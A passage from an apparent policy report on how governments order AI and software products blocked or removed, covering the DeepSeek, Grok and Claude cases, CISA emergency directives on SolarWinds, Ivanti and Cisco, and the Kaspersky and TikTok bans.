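The Garante's second case went differently because the developer denied that Italian regulators had authority over it. On 28 January 2025 the Garante asked the two Chinese companies behind the DeepSeek chatbot what personal data they collected and whether they kept it on servers in China, according to Garante Privacy's *IA*. The companies replied that they had not entered the Italian market and did not plan to, that the GDPR did not apply to them, and that they had removed their app from Italian app stores.

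The Garante issued its order on 30 January. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025) records a check that day, which found that the app had gone from Apple's and Google's stores but the website still worked and people with accounts could still use the service. The Garante concluded that DeepSeek was plainly serving people in Italy. It objected that the company stored their data in China, had no representative in the EU and offered a privacy policy only in English. It ordered both companies to stop processing data about people in Italy as soon as they received the order.

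The regulator's order dates the companies' reply to 29 January, but its press release, *Artificial Intelligence* (Garante Privacy, 2025), gives 30 January as the date the reply arrived. The order also gives 5 December 2025 as the date DeepSeek's privacy policy was updated, which is ten months after the order and presumably a mistake for 2024.

The order against DeepSeek probably achieved much less than the one against OpenAI. DeepSeek had withdrawn its app before the Garante acted, so only the website and existing accounts remained. The order relied on two companies in Hangzhou and Beijing, which rejected its legal basis, to shut those off. It required nothing of internet providers. Disobedience carries criminal penalties and fines, but Italy would struggle to collect fines from a company with no office in the EU. The order called the limitation "definitive" and set no condition for restoring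 the service, although the Garante could still decide otherwise after its investigation.

The order also did not affect DeepSeek's open-weight models. The company had published the weights of its main models, and a person in Milan who runs a copy on their own computer sends DeepSeek no data. That outcome is good for a privacy regulator, but a regulator worried about what the models can do would have gained nothing, because people could still run them.

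### Blocks on downloads and networks

South Korea dealt with DeepSeek more gently. Its Personal Information Protection Commission recommended a pause, and DeepSeek suspended new downloads of its app in the country from the evening of 15 February 2025. The suspension was therefore technically voluntary, not ordered. People who had already installed the app could keep using it, and the website stayed open to everyone. The commission could only advise people not to enter personal information.

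Downloads resumed on 28 April, about ten weeks later. By then the commission had found that DeepSeek had been sending users' data to companies in China and the United States without their consent, and DeepSeek had revised its privacy policy. The suspension slowed the app's spread during the investigation, but it did not by itself stop the transfer of data from people who already had the app.

Indonesia and Malaysia blocked network access to Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, in January 2026 after people used it to make sexualised images of real women and children. Indonesia's communications ministry blocked Grok on 10 January, and Malaysia's communications regulator followed the next day. The Malaysian regulator had already sent the company two notices and judged the replies inadequate because they relied mainly on users to report abuse. Both governments called the blocks temporary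 and made Grok's return depend on better safeguards. Malaysia restored access on 23 January. Indonesia did so on 1 February and warned that it could block Grok again.

A network block of this kind usually works through the domain name system, which browsers use to look up a site's address. The internet provider withholds the address of the blocked site. The model keeps running on its developer's servers, and users can get round the block with a VPN or by looking up the address through a foreign provider. Grok also replies to posts on X, Musk's social network, which neither government blocked. It kept replying to X users in Malaysia, so the block there missed one of the main places where people were making and sharing the images.

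xAI did tighten its image tools that month. Regulators in Europe and elsewhere were pressing the company at the same time, however, so it is hard to say how much the two blocks contributed.

### The instruction to stop using Claude

The US case reversed the usual roles, since the government feared that a developer might switch off a model the military needed. The Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, began using Claude in military operations in 2024, according to a court order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Anthropic later loosened its terms for national security work but still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". He gave Anthropic until 5:01 p.m. on 27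 February 2026 to agree, according to Venable's *Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Declaration Raises Federal Contractor Concerns* (2026). The company refused on 26 February.

The first instructions were social media posts. On 27 February, President Trump told every federal agency to "IMMEDIATELY CEASE" using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then wrote that, effective immediately, no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with the company. *Anthropic Designated a "Supply Chain Risk"* (Mortlock, Mosman and Levine, 2026) points out that neither man cited any legal authority.

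The formal papers followed over the next three weeks. Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under 10 U.S.C. § 3252, part of the defence code, and under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA), which lets an agency exclude a supplier whose products could endanger its systems. Anthropic (2026) told the appeals court that it received notice of the FASCSA designation on 4 March but did not receive Hegseth's written determination until 19 March.

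On 6 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products "as soon as practical" and within 180 days, according to the court's opinion as described in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The order gave staff until 2 September, although the earlier announcement on social media had called for an immediate stop.

In a memorandum setting out the reasons, Under Secretary Emil Michael cited Anthropic's refusal to allow all lawful uses and its ability to change the model's weights and safeguards. He also wrote that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. This made Michael wonder whether the company might "cause their software to stop working". Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding.

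Anthropic also replied that it could not do what Michael feared. Once Claude is running on classified systems, the company "has no ability to access, alter, or shut it down", according to its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). If so, a sudden shutdown was unlikely, and the remaining dispute was about what Anthropic might train into the next version. This lack of access also means that Anthropic could not have removed Claude from those systems itself, so the Pentagon and its contractors had to find and replace each installation.

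### Replacing an embedded model

Claude was part of several military systems, including the Maven Smart System, a platform run by the software company Palantir that the military uses to sort and analyse intelligence. Some contractors faced earlier deadlines than the Pentagon's own. The Air Force Research Laboratory told its contractors to find and remove every Anthropic product by 1 September, according to TechNews' *封殺速度加快，美空軍內部下令全面移除 Anthropic 期限比五角大廈還早* (2026).

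In June, when Commerce restricted Fable 5, Hegseth wrote that the Pentagon had kicked Anthropic "out of our building—forever", Rozenshtein reports. The removal was still unfinished on 10 September, eight days after the 180-day limit. Michael said that day that about 90 percent of classified work had moved to other models and that he expected the rest to move by the end of the month. He told reporters that Maven had switched months earlier, according to Vincent (2026) in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*.

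The BBC reported on 5 October that the Pentagon had stopped using Claude. Citing that report, *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026) describes the removal as about two months late because Claude was in so many systems. The delay was just over one month if counted from the 180-day limit to the date of the BBC report. The Pentagon took about seven months to replace Claude, although its leaders had wanted it gone at once.

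Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said in October that the change had no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). The Pentagon now uses models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, along with open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron, and people building applications on Palantir's software choose among them. Michael claimed that Maven's users much preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude. Both men had reasons to play down the trouble, since Sankar's company sells the system and Michael had argued for the removal. Neither gave figures on cost, staff time or errors.

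One official told Vincent that a task that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes with Claude at home. This is weak evidence that the order caused harm, because the official blamed the Pentagon's chatbot platform, which could not run AI agents or read email. The platform would have had the same limits with a different model.

Michael did concede that the Pentagon had made a mistake by relying on a single model. A department that already had a second model approved for classified work could have moved much faster. Seven months is therefore a fair estimate of how long removal takes an unprepared organisation, but probably too long for one that can switch models easily. The Pentagon could also take that long only because there was no emergency. A department that believed Claude was about to fail or do damage could have turned it off in a day and accepted the disruption.

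### Two laws and two courts

Anthropic had to sue in two places because the two laws send challenges to different courts (Mayer Brown, 2026). The federal trial court in San Francisco heard the case about section 3252 and the wider bans, and the D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington, heard the case about FASCSA.

The San Francisco court sided with Anthropic on 26 March and blocked both the section 3252 designation and the government-wide ban while the case continued. The government appealed. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to pause the FASCSA designation, although it accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer "some irreparable harm" (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*, 2026). The judges weighed a limited financial loss to one company against interfering in the military's supply of AI during an active conflict (Civil Rights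 Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Civilian agencies were therefore free to use Claude from late March, while the Pentagon continued to remove it.

Judge Rita Lin gave her final ruling in San Francisco on 27 August. Her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes the government's record for its actions as "slim". Lin found that designating Anthropic a supply chain risk was "unlawful retaliation", according to *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026). She permanently blocked the wider bans but left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude, a distinction that *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) treats as central to the ruling. In her view, a customer may drop a supplier whose terms it dislikes,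 but the government may not use its other powers to punish that supplier for refusing.

Four weeks later, on 25 September, the D.C. Circuit upheld the FASCSA designation by two votes to one. The decision depended largely on the meaning of "manipulate". The law covers the risk of someone manipulating a product so that it fails to work. Judge Gregory Katsas held for the majority that a good motive makes no difference, so training Claude to refuse certain military tasks could count as manipulation. The majority dismissed the point that Anthropic has no kill switch, because the company shapes each new version and the Pentagon could not keep using an old one for ever.

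Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She noted that the law lists "manipulate" alongside words such as "sabotage", and concluded that it covers only deceptive and subversive acts. Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly. She warned that, on the majority's reading, any company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

Henderson has the better argument on the wording, since announcing a restriction in a contract is quite different from hiding a flaw in a product. The majority's strongest point is the practical one that a military unit that finds mid-operation that its software will not perform a task is in the same position whatever the developer's motive. But a clear contract or a different supplier can deal with that problem, and neither requires a finding that the first supplier is a threat to national security.

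The ruling also makes it easier for an agency to act before hearing from the company. Hegseth had skipped the advance notice that FASCSA normally requires, citing urgency. The majority held that any error was harmless because Anthropic responded afterwards and did not change his mind. It also held that the Constitution allowed a later hearing because of the need to move quickly. The claim of urgency is hard to reconcile with a removal period of 180 days, although an agency may need to stop new installations at once even if removing existing ones takes months.

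Both courts can be right about the statutes, because section 3252 defines a supply-chain risk more narrowly than the other statute does. But they disagree about the government's motive. Lin found direct evidence that Anthropic's public criticism had prompted the government's actions, while the D.C. Circuit attributed the exclusion to Anthropic's refusal to accept the contract term.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, according to Huamani (2026) in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its systems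 and bar contractors from using it on defence work. Contractors may still use it for their other customers. Even a complete victory for Anthropic would not bring Claude back to the Pentagon, which has already replaced it and does not have to buy it again.

### Reach and the kind of danger

An order to a developer works only if the developer is willing to obey or has enough business in the country to fear the penalties. OpenAI met both conditions in Italy, while DeepSeek, by its own account, met neither. A network block is useful against a developer that refuses, because local internet providers carry it out. But providers block web addresses, and the same model can be available through many of them, so a block on a chatbot's website would not have affected a company that used the model inside its own product.

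National orders work best against harms that occur where the service is used. When ChatGPT stopped serving Italy, it stopped collecting new conversations from people there. The Grok blocks were less effective because someone in another country could still make an image of a woman in Jakarta. A national block would do very little to prevent hacking with an AI model. If Italy alone had blocked Fable 5, an attacker in Brazil could still have used it against an Italian bank, while the bank's security staff would have lost access.

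An order to government users has the narrowest reach, because the service stays available to the public. But it is the only one of these measures that could have removed Claude from the Pentagon's classified networks. Anthropic says it had no access to those networks, and a block on the public internet would not have affected them. To shut down a private installation at a bank or a hospital, the government would need a law that let it give orders to the customer.

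## Emergency directives to US federal agencies

US law already lets the government give orders to its own civilian agencies as software customers. Under section 3553(h) of *Title 44* of the U.S. Code (2024), the Secretary of Homeland Security may issue an emergency directive to the head of an agency about any information system that the agency runs or that others run for it. Another statute passes this power to the director of CISA. The law does not specify types of product, so a directive could cover an AI model on an agency's systems as well as a firewall.

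### Who must obey

CISA can issue an emergency directive only when a known or reasonably suspected threat, vulnerability or incident puts an agency's information security at substantial risk. It can act before a break-in. In August 2025 it issued a directive about a flaw in Microsoft Exchange, an email system, although it knew of no attacks that used the flaw. Section 3554 makes agency heads responsible for complying with these directives.

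The law also requires each CISA directive to give reasons and a duration, use the "least intrusive means possible" and last no longer than practicable. Congress must receive an annual report on the actions taken. The duration rule seems to have had little effect, since CISA's Ivanti directive had no end date and stayed in force until every agency had complied or CISA ended it some other way.

If a directive would be too slow against an imminent threat, the Secretary can authorise the use of the Department of Homeland Security's intrusion-prevention tools on agency systems. The Secretary must make that decision personally, after finding that the danger outweighs the harm the tools would probably cause. An ordinary directive requires no such finding, even though disconnecting a product may well disrupt an agency more than filtering its traffic would.

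Military and intelligence systems are exempt from these directives because Congress gave oversight of them to the Secretary of Defense and the Director of National Intelligence. The military exemption applies to systems holding information whose exposure or destruction would have a "debilitating impact" on the Defense Department's mission. Read literally, the exemption does not cover routine systems such as a canteen booking page, but in practice CISA disclaims authority over every system the department operates. It therefore could not have ordered the Pentagon to remove Claude.

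Emergency directives are addressed to the heads of federal agencies, so they do not bind private companies. They cover a company's machine only while it handles information on an agency's behalf. A private hospital with an Ivanti device, for example, received only advice, in an alert in which CISA "strongly encourages" all organisations to fix the flaws. Homeland Security would need a new law to order an AI developer to do anything, and one bill would grant that power.

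### How the Ivanti order escalated

Ivanti disclosed two flaws in its remote-access products on 10 January 2024. One let an attacker skip the login, and the other let a logged-in administrator run any command. By combining them, an attacker could take over a device from the internet. Ivanti had no patch yet, only a stopgap configuration file.

CISA first tried to keep the devices running. Its *ED 24-01* (2024), issued on Friday 19 January, gave agencies until 11:59 p.m. the following Monday to load the file, which disabled or degraded some management features. Agencies then had to run a tool that rebooted each device while checking it for tampering. At this stage, they had to disconnect a device only if they found signs of compromise.

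That approach depended on the checking tool, but some intruders had learned to leave so few traces that the tool could miss them. On 31 January CISA therefore ordered agencies to disconnect all of the devices, rather than only those with signs of compromise, by 11:59 p.m. on 2 February.

SecurityWeek's *CISA Sets 48-Hour Deadline for Removal of Insecure Ivanti Products* (2024) reported that Ivanti began releasing patches on the same day, after missing its own timetable, and disclosed two more flaws. An order to install the patches would have fixed the flaws but not dealt with intruders who had already exploited them, and who might have hidden software on the device or copied the passwords stored there.

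Reconnection required an upgrade that fixed the vulnerability, a factory reset and rebuild meant to remove hidden software, and new certificates, keys and passwords that made stolen ones useless.

CISA also told agencies to assume that intruders had compromised the network accounts linked to the device. By 1 March, each agency had to reset the passwords for accounts on its own servers twice and cancel the digital tickets and tokens that keep people logged in, because an intruder can sometimes keep using a stolen ticket after the password changes. Agencies had to do this even if they did not plan to use Ivanti again.

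On 8 February Ivanti reported another flaw and replaced the patches it had released a week earlier. CISA revised its order the next day. Agencies that had already reconnected devices had until 12 February to install the new patch, and they had to install later patches within 48 hours of release.

In the same revision, CISA warned that a sophisticated intruder might have planted software that could lie dormant and survive a factory reset, the main condition for reconnection. An agency could therefore complete every step and still not know whether its device was clean. CISA allowed agencies to reconnect devices anyway, but told them that running the devices carried "significant risk". Permanent replacement was safer for any agency that could afford it.

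### SolarWinds and the claim of a first

CISA had issued a more abrupt order three years before the Ivanti one, which SecurityWeek called "unprecedented". In December 2020 it learned that intruders had planted a backdoor in Orion, a SolarWinds product that large organisations use to monitor their networks. The US government later attributed the operation to Russia's foreign intelligence service. On Sunday 13 December, CISA issued *ED 21-01*, which required agencies to "immediately disconnect or power down" the listed versions. Their chief information officers had to attest by noon on Monday that the agencies had complied. Defense One (2020) counted it as only the fifth emergency directive in CISA's history.

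The Ivanti order was broader than the Orion order in that it covered every version of two products rather than a range of versions. Homeland Security had already told agencies in 2017 to remove Kaspersky's entire product line, but over a period of months. At most, the Ivanti order was the first to cover every version and set a deadline of days.

CISA's 2020 SolarWinds order was too broad because CISA issued it in haste. According to Defense One, it covered all versions from 2019.4 to 2020.2.1 HF1, including the last, which SolarWinds was urging customers to install as the safe version. On 18 December CISA narrowed the list to five infected versions, which did not include 2020.2.1 HF1. Any agency that had already installed that version on SolarWinds' advice had to switch off a copy without the backdoor.

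CISA was probably still right to err on the side of disconnecting too many versions. It knew of no other way to stop the attack that Sunday, and missing an infected version would have left Russian intelligence inside a network. Agencies with clean copies lost some monitoring and had extra work, but CISA narrowed the list within five days, which limited the damage.

Acting quickly also risked destroying evidence, because any traces of an intruder in a computer's working memory disappear when the power goes off. CISA told agencies with trained staff to copy the memory before disconnecting anything, and told the rest to disconnect immediately. It later explained that an agency able to collect evidence, or to hire someone who could, should take the machine off the network but leave it running.

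Getting Orion back took much longer than switching it off. CISA published detailed conditions on 6 January 2021, 24 days after the order, and they depended on what had happened in each network:

- Where no infected version had ever run, the agency could use Orion after upgrading and securing it.
- Where an infected copy had only made its first contact with the attackers' server, the agency could rebuild after a forensic investigation and a report to CISA.
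- Where intruders had gone further, the machines that had run infected versions had to stay disconnected until CISA had been consulted.

In April 2021, CISA gave agencies until 16 July to complete its instructions for removing intruders from the worst-affected networks. The deadline was seven months after the order to disconnect, and agencies that could not meet it could submit a plan with a later date.

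Every agency that wanted to run Orion had to use at least the version that the National Security Agency had examined and found free of the known malicious code. It also had to accept the remaining risk, disconnect the server from the public internet and keep its logs for at least 180 days. CISA pointed out that the intruders had long had access to the system SolarWinds used to build Orion, so they might know of flaws that nobody else had found.

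Agencies needed evidence about each network before they could use Orion again, whereas they could use an Ivanti device again after completing a standard set of steps. Evidence is the better basis for letting a product return, but collecting it takes skilled people and weeks of work. Some agencies had no one who could do a forensic analysis. CISA told those that also could not search for known signs of the attack to assume that intruders had broken in.

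### Disconnection orders in 2025 and 2026

CISA's later orders have been more selective. *ED 25-03*, issued on 25 September 2025, concerned Cisco firewalls that attackers had altered in a way that preserved their access through reboots and upgrades. Agencies had until the end of the next day to send CISA a copy of the memory from each internet-facing firewall of the main affected type. If analysis of the copy detected a compromise, the agency had to disconnect the device immediately but leave it switched on.

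Among devices that passed this test, agencies had to permanently disconnect by 30 September any model whose Cisco support ended by that date, because it would receive no further patches. Newer models could stay connected once patched. An agency that could not do without an old device could keep it temporarily if it installed the latest update, told CISA which critical need prevented disconnection and planned to retire the device.

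This order fits the statute's demand for the least intrusive means much better than a blanket disconnection does. It also relied less on trust, since agencies had to submit technical evidence rather than only assurances. But this approach requires a test that works. Intruders could evade the test available for the Ivanti devices, so CISA had good reason to treat every device as suspect.

Three weeks later CISA issued Emergency Directive 26-01 in response to a theft rather than a wave of break-ins. A group linked to a foreign state had stolen part of the source code for F5's BIG-IP, a product line that manages network traffic, along with information about its vulnerabilities. FedRAMP's *Responding to CISA Emergency Directive 26-01* (2025) told cloud providers to patch affected devices by 22 October and to disconnect and decommission any that F5 no longer supported.

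In February 2026 CISA ordered agencies to remove unsupported equipment under what ExecutiveGov identifies as Binding Operational Directive 26-02, a type of order CISA uses for lasting requirements rather than emergencies. It covers devices at the edge of a network, such as routers and firewalls. Agencies have three months to list these devices and 18 months to remove every unsupported one, according to TechSpot. The Cisco directive had given them five days. Agencies can evidently remove a few known models quickly, but CISA does not expect them to remove whole categories of equipment that fast.

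Other emergency orders have relied on patching. On 25 February 2026, CISA gave agencies two days to update a Cisco system that manages networks across many sites (MeriTalk, 2026). Agencies that found an intruder had gained full control of the system had to rebuild it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Issues Emergency Directive Over Exploited Cisco SD-WAN Flaws*.

On Tuesday 27 October 2026, CISA gave agencies until Thursday to deal with flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites run on. *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the extent of successful attacks was still unclear. Ordering agencies to disconnect PHP would have taken down every government website that depends on it. Emergency removal is realistic only for a product that people can manage without for a while.

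### Did agencies comply?

The directives set precise deadlines but do not show how many agencies met them. For both Orion and Ivanti, CISA relied mainly on agencies' own reports. A week after the Ivanti deadline, CISA issued a revised order telling any agency that had not yet disconnected its devices to "do so immediately". This suggests that CISA thought some agencies might be late, although the instruction may have been a precaution.

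An agency can also apply a directive only to the devices it knows about. CISA often set the deadline for a full inventory after the deadline for action. In January 2024, agencies had to apply Ivanti's stopgap by the 22nd but report their complete inventory on the 26th. In September 2025, the deadline for removing old Cisco devices came two days before the inventory deadline. A forgotten device could stay online while the agency truthfully reported that it had dealt with every device it had found. The problem is worse for a component built into other products, such as Log4j, which CISA addressed in a December 2021 directive.

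The February 2026 order reversed the sequence, requiring agencies to submit a first inventory one day and apply the patch the next. This is better because CISA can compare the inventory with its own information while there is still time to act. But agencies have barely a day to search their networks, so the first inventory is likely to be incomplete.

Most outside evidence of compliance comes from related areas, and it isn't encouraging. *Here’s how experts think CISA should tell agencies to protect OT* (Starks, 2026) reports that government auditors have found that agencies failed to take required security steps for operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk* notes that an earlier standing directive required agencies to patch known flaws by set dates but did not penalise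 those that missed them.

In June, CISA replaced that regime with one that requires agencies to quickly fix the most dangerous flaws and lets them defer the rest (CISA, 2026). CyberScoop reported that Tod Beardsley, who used to run CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws, doubted that a three-day deadline would work across more than a hundred agencies.

None of this evidence includes a compliance rate for the Ivanti order, which was easier to carry out. Only about 15 agencies used the products, and an official described the government's exposure as "limited", according to Federal News Network. Unplugging a device is also quicker than testing and installing a patch, and the agencies had reported their inventories the week before. Most of them probably met the deadline, but that is an inference from these circumstances.

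CISA promised to send a status report on the Ivanti order to four executive branch officials: the Secretary of Homeland Security, the National Cyber Director, the head of the White House budget office and the federal chief information security officer. The directive did not require CISA to publish the report.

### Bringing in the cloud suppliers

Agencies keep much of their information on outside companies' servers, but they remain legally responsible and must find out what their suppliers run and make sure they comply. During the Orion response, agencies had to list all their externally hosted systems and contact the providers directly. If a commercial provider had an infected version, each affected customer agency had to report it to CISA, so CISA could receive several reports about one infection.

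FedRAMP has since taken on more of this work. For the Ivanti order, it asked affected providers to respond by 1 p.m. on Monday 5 February 2024, about 11 hours before the agencies' own reports were due. If an affected provider did not respond, its customers were to contact it themselves.

The rule for providers that did not respond was much looser for the F5 order in October 2025, when FedRAMP told agencies to assume that a provider was unaffected if they heard nothing from it. Agencies would have been unable to distinguish a provider that had missed the email from one with no F5 devices. This default saves work for hundreds of unaffected companies, but in an emergency it hides the providers that most need attention.

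By February 2026 FedRAMP had closed this gap. Its *Emergency Directive 26-03 Mitigate Vulnerabilities in Cisco-SD WAN Systems* (2026) went to every provider in its marketplace, and each had to return a form within two days even if it had no affected equipment. FedRAMP explained that a central answer would spare agencies and providers much duplicate work. It was still testing its process for contacting providers in an emergency, so it waived the penalties attached to that process, though providers could still face consequences for poor incident response.

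On 11 March, CISA (2026) added a requirement that agencies send logs from the Cisco systems, including those that third parties hosted for them, to CISA's central log store. CISA can use the logs to look for intruders itself instead of waiting for an agency or its supplier to notice them.

### Effects on remote work and monitoring

ASIS International's *CISA Issues Emergency Directive to Address Vulnerabilities in Remote Work Software* explains that the Ivanti products let employees connect to their workplace remotely. An agency could have moved its staff to a second remote-access system if it had one. Otherwise, it would have had to call them into the office or leave them cut off from internal systems until it had rebuilt its devices. The deadline fell late on a Friday, so agencies had the weekend to prepare for the next working week.

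The scale of this disruption is hard to establish from the official documents. CISA's original Ivanti directive and its two revisions describe the danger in detail but do not estimate how many people would lose access, for how long or at what cost. The FAA, by contrast, estimated the labour cost of the A320 repair. Section 3553(h) requires CISA to minimise a directive's impact but not to estimate it. Agencies could supply much of the missing information from their own records by comparing the number of remote connections on ordinary days with the number after 2 February.

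Switching off Orion deprived administrators of a tool for watching their networks just as they needed to search those networks for intruders. CISA recognised the problem when it told agencies to balance Orion's risks against its benefits for "agency network visibility", but it did not measure the loss. Agencies that resumed using Orion also faced restrictions. A copy running in one company's cloud could no longer monitor anything outside that cloud, so an agency that had used one copy to watch several clouds would have needed another arrangement.

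Some of the disruption would have happened without any order, because an agency with an intruder in its network has to rebuild machines and change passwords anyway. The order itself caused only the additional disruption, mainly at agencies whose devices were clean. Comparing agencies with private companies, which were free to keep their Ivanti devices running, could help separate the two and might also show whether disconnection prevented break-ins. The comparison would have to account for companies that followed CISA's advice voluntarily and for foreign spies' greater interest in government networks.

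## Bans on software already used by the public

Unlike federal agencies, members of the public number in the millions, and the government has no list of which programs they run. So when US officials acted against Kaspersky's antivirus software and the video app TikTok, they imposed the requirements on the companies that supplied or carried them.

### Kaspersky in government networks

In September 2017 the Acting Secretary of Homeland Security told civilian agencies to remove Kaspersky's products because officials feared that the Russian government could use them to get into federal computers. The deadlines were months long because the order responded to a risk rather than an attack in progress. CISA's *BOD 17-01* gave agencies 30 days to find the software, 60 days to submit a removal plan and 90 days to start carrying it out. Agencies then had to report every 30 days until they had removed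 all of it, but the directive set no deadline for finishing. Each plan had to include the number of computers affected, the costs and any security functions the agency would lose, so Homeland Security could gauge the disruption in advance.

The directive did not cover Kaspersky code inside other companies' products. Congress closed that gap in December 2017 with a law that barred the whole federal government, including the military, from using anything Kaspersky had developed "in whole or in part". The ban took effect on 1 October 2018.

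Kaspersky sued over both the directive and the law, arguing that the law was a bill of attainder, an act of Congress that punishes a named party without a trial. The D.C. Circuit ruled against the company on 30 November 2018 in *Kaspersky Lab, Inc. v. United States Department of Homeland Security* (Tatel, 2018). The court held that the law was a reasonable precaution and that Congress did not have to wait for proof of harm. The suit over the directive failed because striking down the directive would not have helped Kaspersky while the broader law stood.

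Kaspersky had suggested that the government could instead bar it from new contracts. Tatel replied that this would leave previously purchased software on agency computers. He also stressed that the government had stopped only its own use and that everyone else could still buy the products. His ruling therefore gave little direct support to a ban on sales to the public.

### The 2024 sales ban

For that, the Commerce Department used its rules on information and communications technology and services, known as the ICTS rules. They rest on an executive order and on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which lets a president restrict dealings with foreign parties in a declared emergency. The rules cover technology from suppliers that a "foreign adversary" such as Russia owns, controls or has jurisdiction over. Commerce can forbid a transaction, or attach conditions to it,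 on any of three grounds:

- an undue risk of sabotage to US technology;
- an undue risk of catastrophic effects on critical infrastructure or the digital economy;
- some other unacceptable risk to national security or to Americans' safety.

Commerce could in principle use these rules against a Chinese AI developer, but not against an American one like Anthropic.

The procedure is slow. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Final Determination* (2024), the Justice Department referred the case in August 2021. Commerce subpoenaed Kaspersky in May 2022, sent it a proposed ban in October 2023 and received its written reply in January 2024. The Commerce Secretary signed the final decision on 14 June 2024, almost 34 months after the referral. It was the first final decision under the ICTS rules, which were still in interim form. Commerce completed them in December 2024, according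 to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Securing the Information and Communications Technology and Services Supply Chain* (2024).

Commerce objected that Kaspersky's antivirus software runs at the core of the operating system, where it can reach every file, and that Russian law obliges the company to help the country's security service. Kaspersky offered to change its US staffing and technical safeguards, but Commerce rejected the changes as inadequate. The published decision describes what Russia could do with the software's access rather than anything it had done. Commerce put its detailed answer to Kaspersky's proposals in a confidential appendix, so outsiders can't check whether a milder measure would have worked.

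From 20 July 2024, the ban stopped Kaspersky from making new agreements with US customers. From 29 September, Kaspersky could no longer send them updates or run its cloud service, which analyses suspicious files from users' computers. Resellers and companies that built Kaspersky's code into their own products also had to stop on that day. Commerce allowed the extra weeks so that users could find a replacement, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Kaspersky Lab, Inc. Prohibition*.

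### What happens when updates stop

Antivirus software recognises much malicious software by comparing files with a list of known signatures, which the supplier constantly updates. A copy of Kaspersky last updated on 28 September would still have started with the computer and scanned its files, but its protection would have gradually weakened. It could have caught a virus from August but might well have missed one written in November. It would also have received no more fixes to its own code, which is a serious weakness in a program with such deep access to the computer.

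One of Commerce's fears was that Russia would make Kaspersky withhold signatures from selected American customers and leave them exposed. The update ban prevented updates from being used to plant malicious code, but it also cut off signatures for all American customers. They had a grace period in which to switch, but anyone who missed the news or put off switching would have been left with the kind of weakness Commerce wanted to prevent. An update ban therefore makes sense only if most users switch in time.

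The ban also depended on Kaspersky obeying it, because Commerce did not order internet providers to block Kaspersky's update servers. The company chose to leave the US market and arranged for Pango Group, an American security company, to take over its customers. On 19 September, ten days before the deadline, users found that an update had deleted Kaspersky and installed Pango's UltraAV in its place. SecurityWeek's *Kaspersky’s US Exit Sparks Outrage as UltraAV Takes Over Systems Without Consent* put the US customer base at roughly one million. Commerce's announcement gave only a worldwide figure of more than 400 million users.

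Many customers complained that they had been switched to UltraAV without being asked. Some could not uninstall it, or found that it came back after a restart. Pango Group's *Statement on Kaspersky U.S. Customers Transition to UltraAV* says that notices began on 5 September, by email and in the app, and that the automatic switch was meant to avoid a gap in protection. But SecurityWeek reported that many users missed the email and that no notice appeared on their computers before the change.

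Both sides had a point. Without the switch, many people would probably have kept the old product for months as its protection got worse. But the switch proved Commerce's argument about access, as the former National Security Agency official Rob Joyce observed, because Kaspersky had replaced the security software on its customers' machines without their consent. Kaspersky did this without the court order that US authorities have needed to delete malicious software from private computers. For a government that wants installed software removed quickly, a cooperative supplier with a working update channel is far more effective than a ban on updates.

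Google removed Kaspersky's apps from its Play store worldwide, although the ban covered only the United States and US customers. Kaspersky called this an "overinterpretation" and said that apps already on people's phones would keep working and receiving virus data. Google attributed the removal to "a variety of restrictions", according to TechRadar's *Google officially kicks Kaspersky antivirus software app off the Play Store*. It may have been referring to the Entity List, which restricts exports to the companies on it. Commerce added three Kaspersky companies to that list the same day as the ban. Google can offer different apps in different countries, so its decision looks more like caution than technical necessity.

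### A law for app stores and hosting companies

TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, has operations in China and develops the app's recommendation algorithm there. US officials feared that the Chinese government would obtain Americans' data through the company. In August 2020 President Trump tried to ban dealings with ByteDance under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which the Commerce Department later used against Kaspersky. According to the Supreme Court's *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025), federal courts blocked the restrictions before they took effect because they exceeded the president's powers under IEEPA.

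Congress then passed its own law, the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act, which took effect in stages from 24 April 2024. It forbade other companies to help distribute, maintain or update TikTok in the United States, whether through an app store or by hosting it, but did not forbid anyone to use the app. The Act's text, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Prohibition on transfer of personally identifiable sensitive data of United States individuals* (2024), defines hosting broadly enough to include cloud computing, file storage and the servers that look up web addresses.

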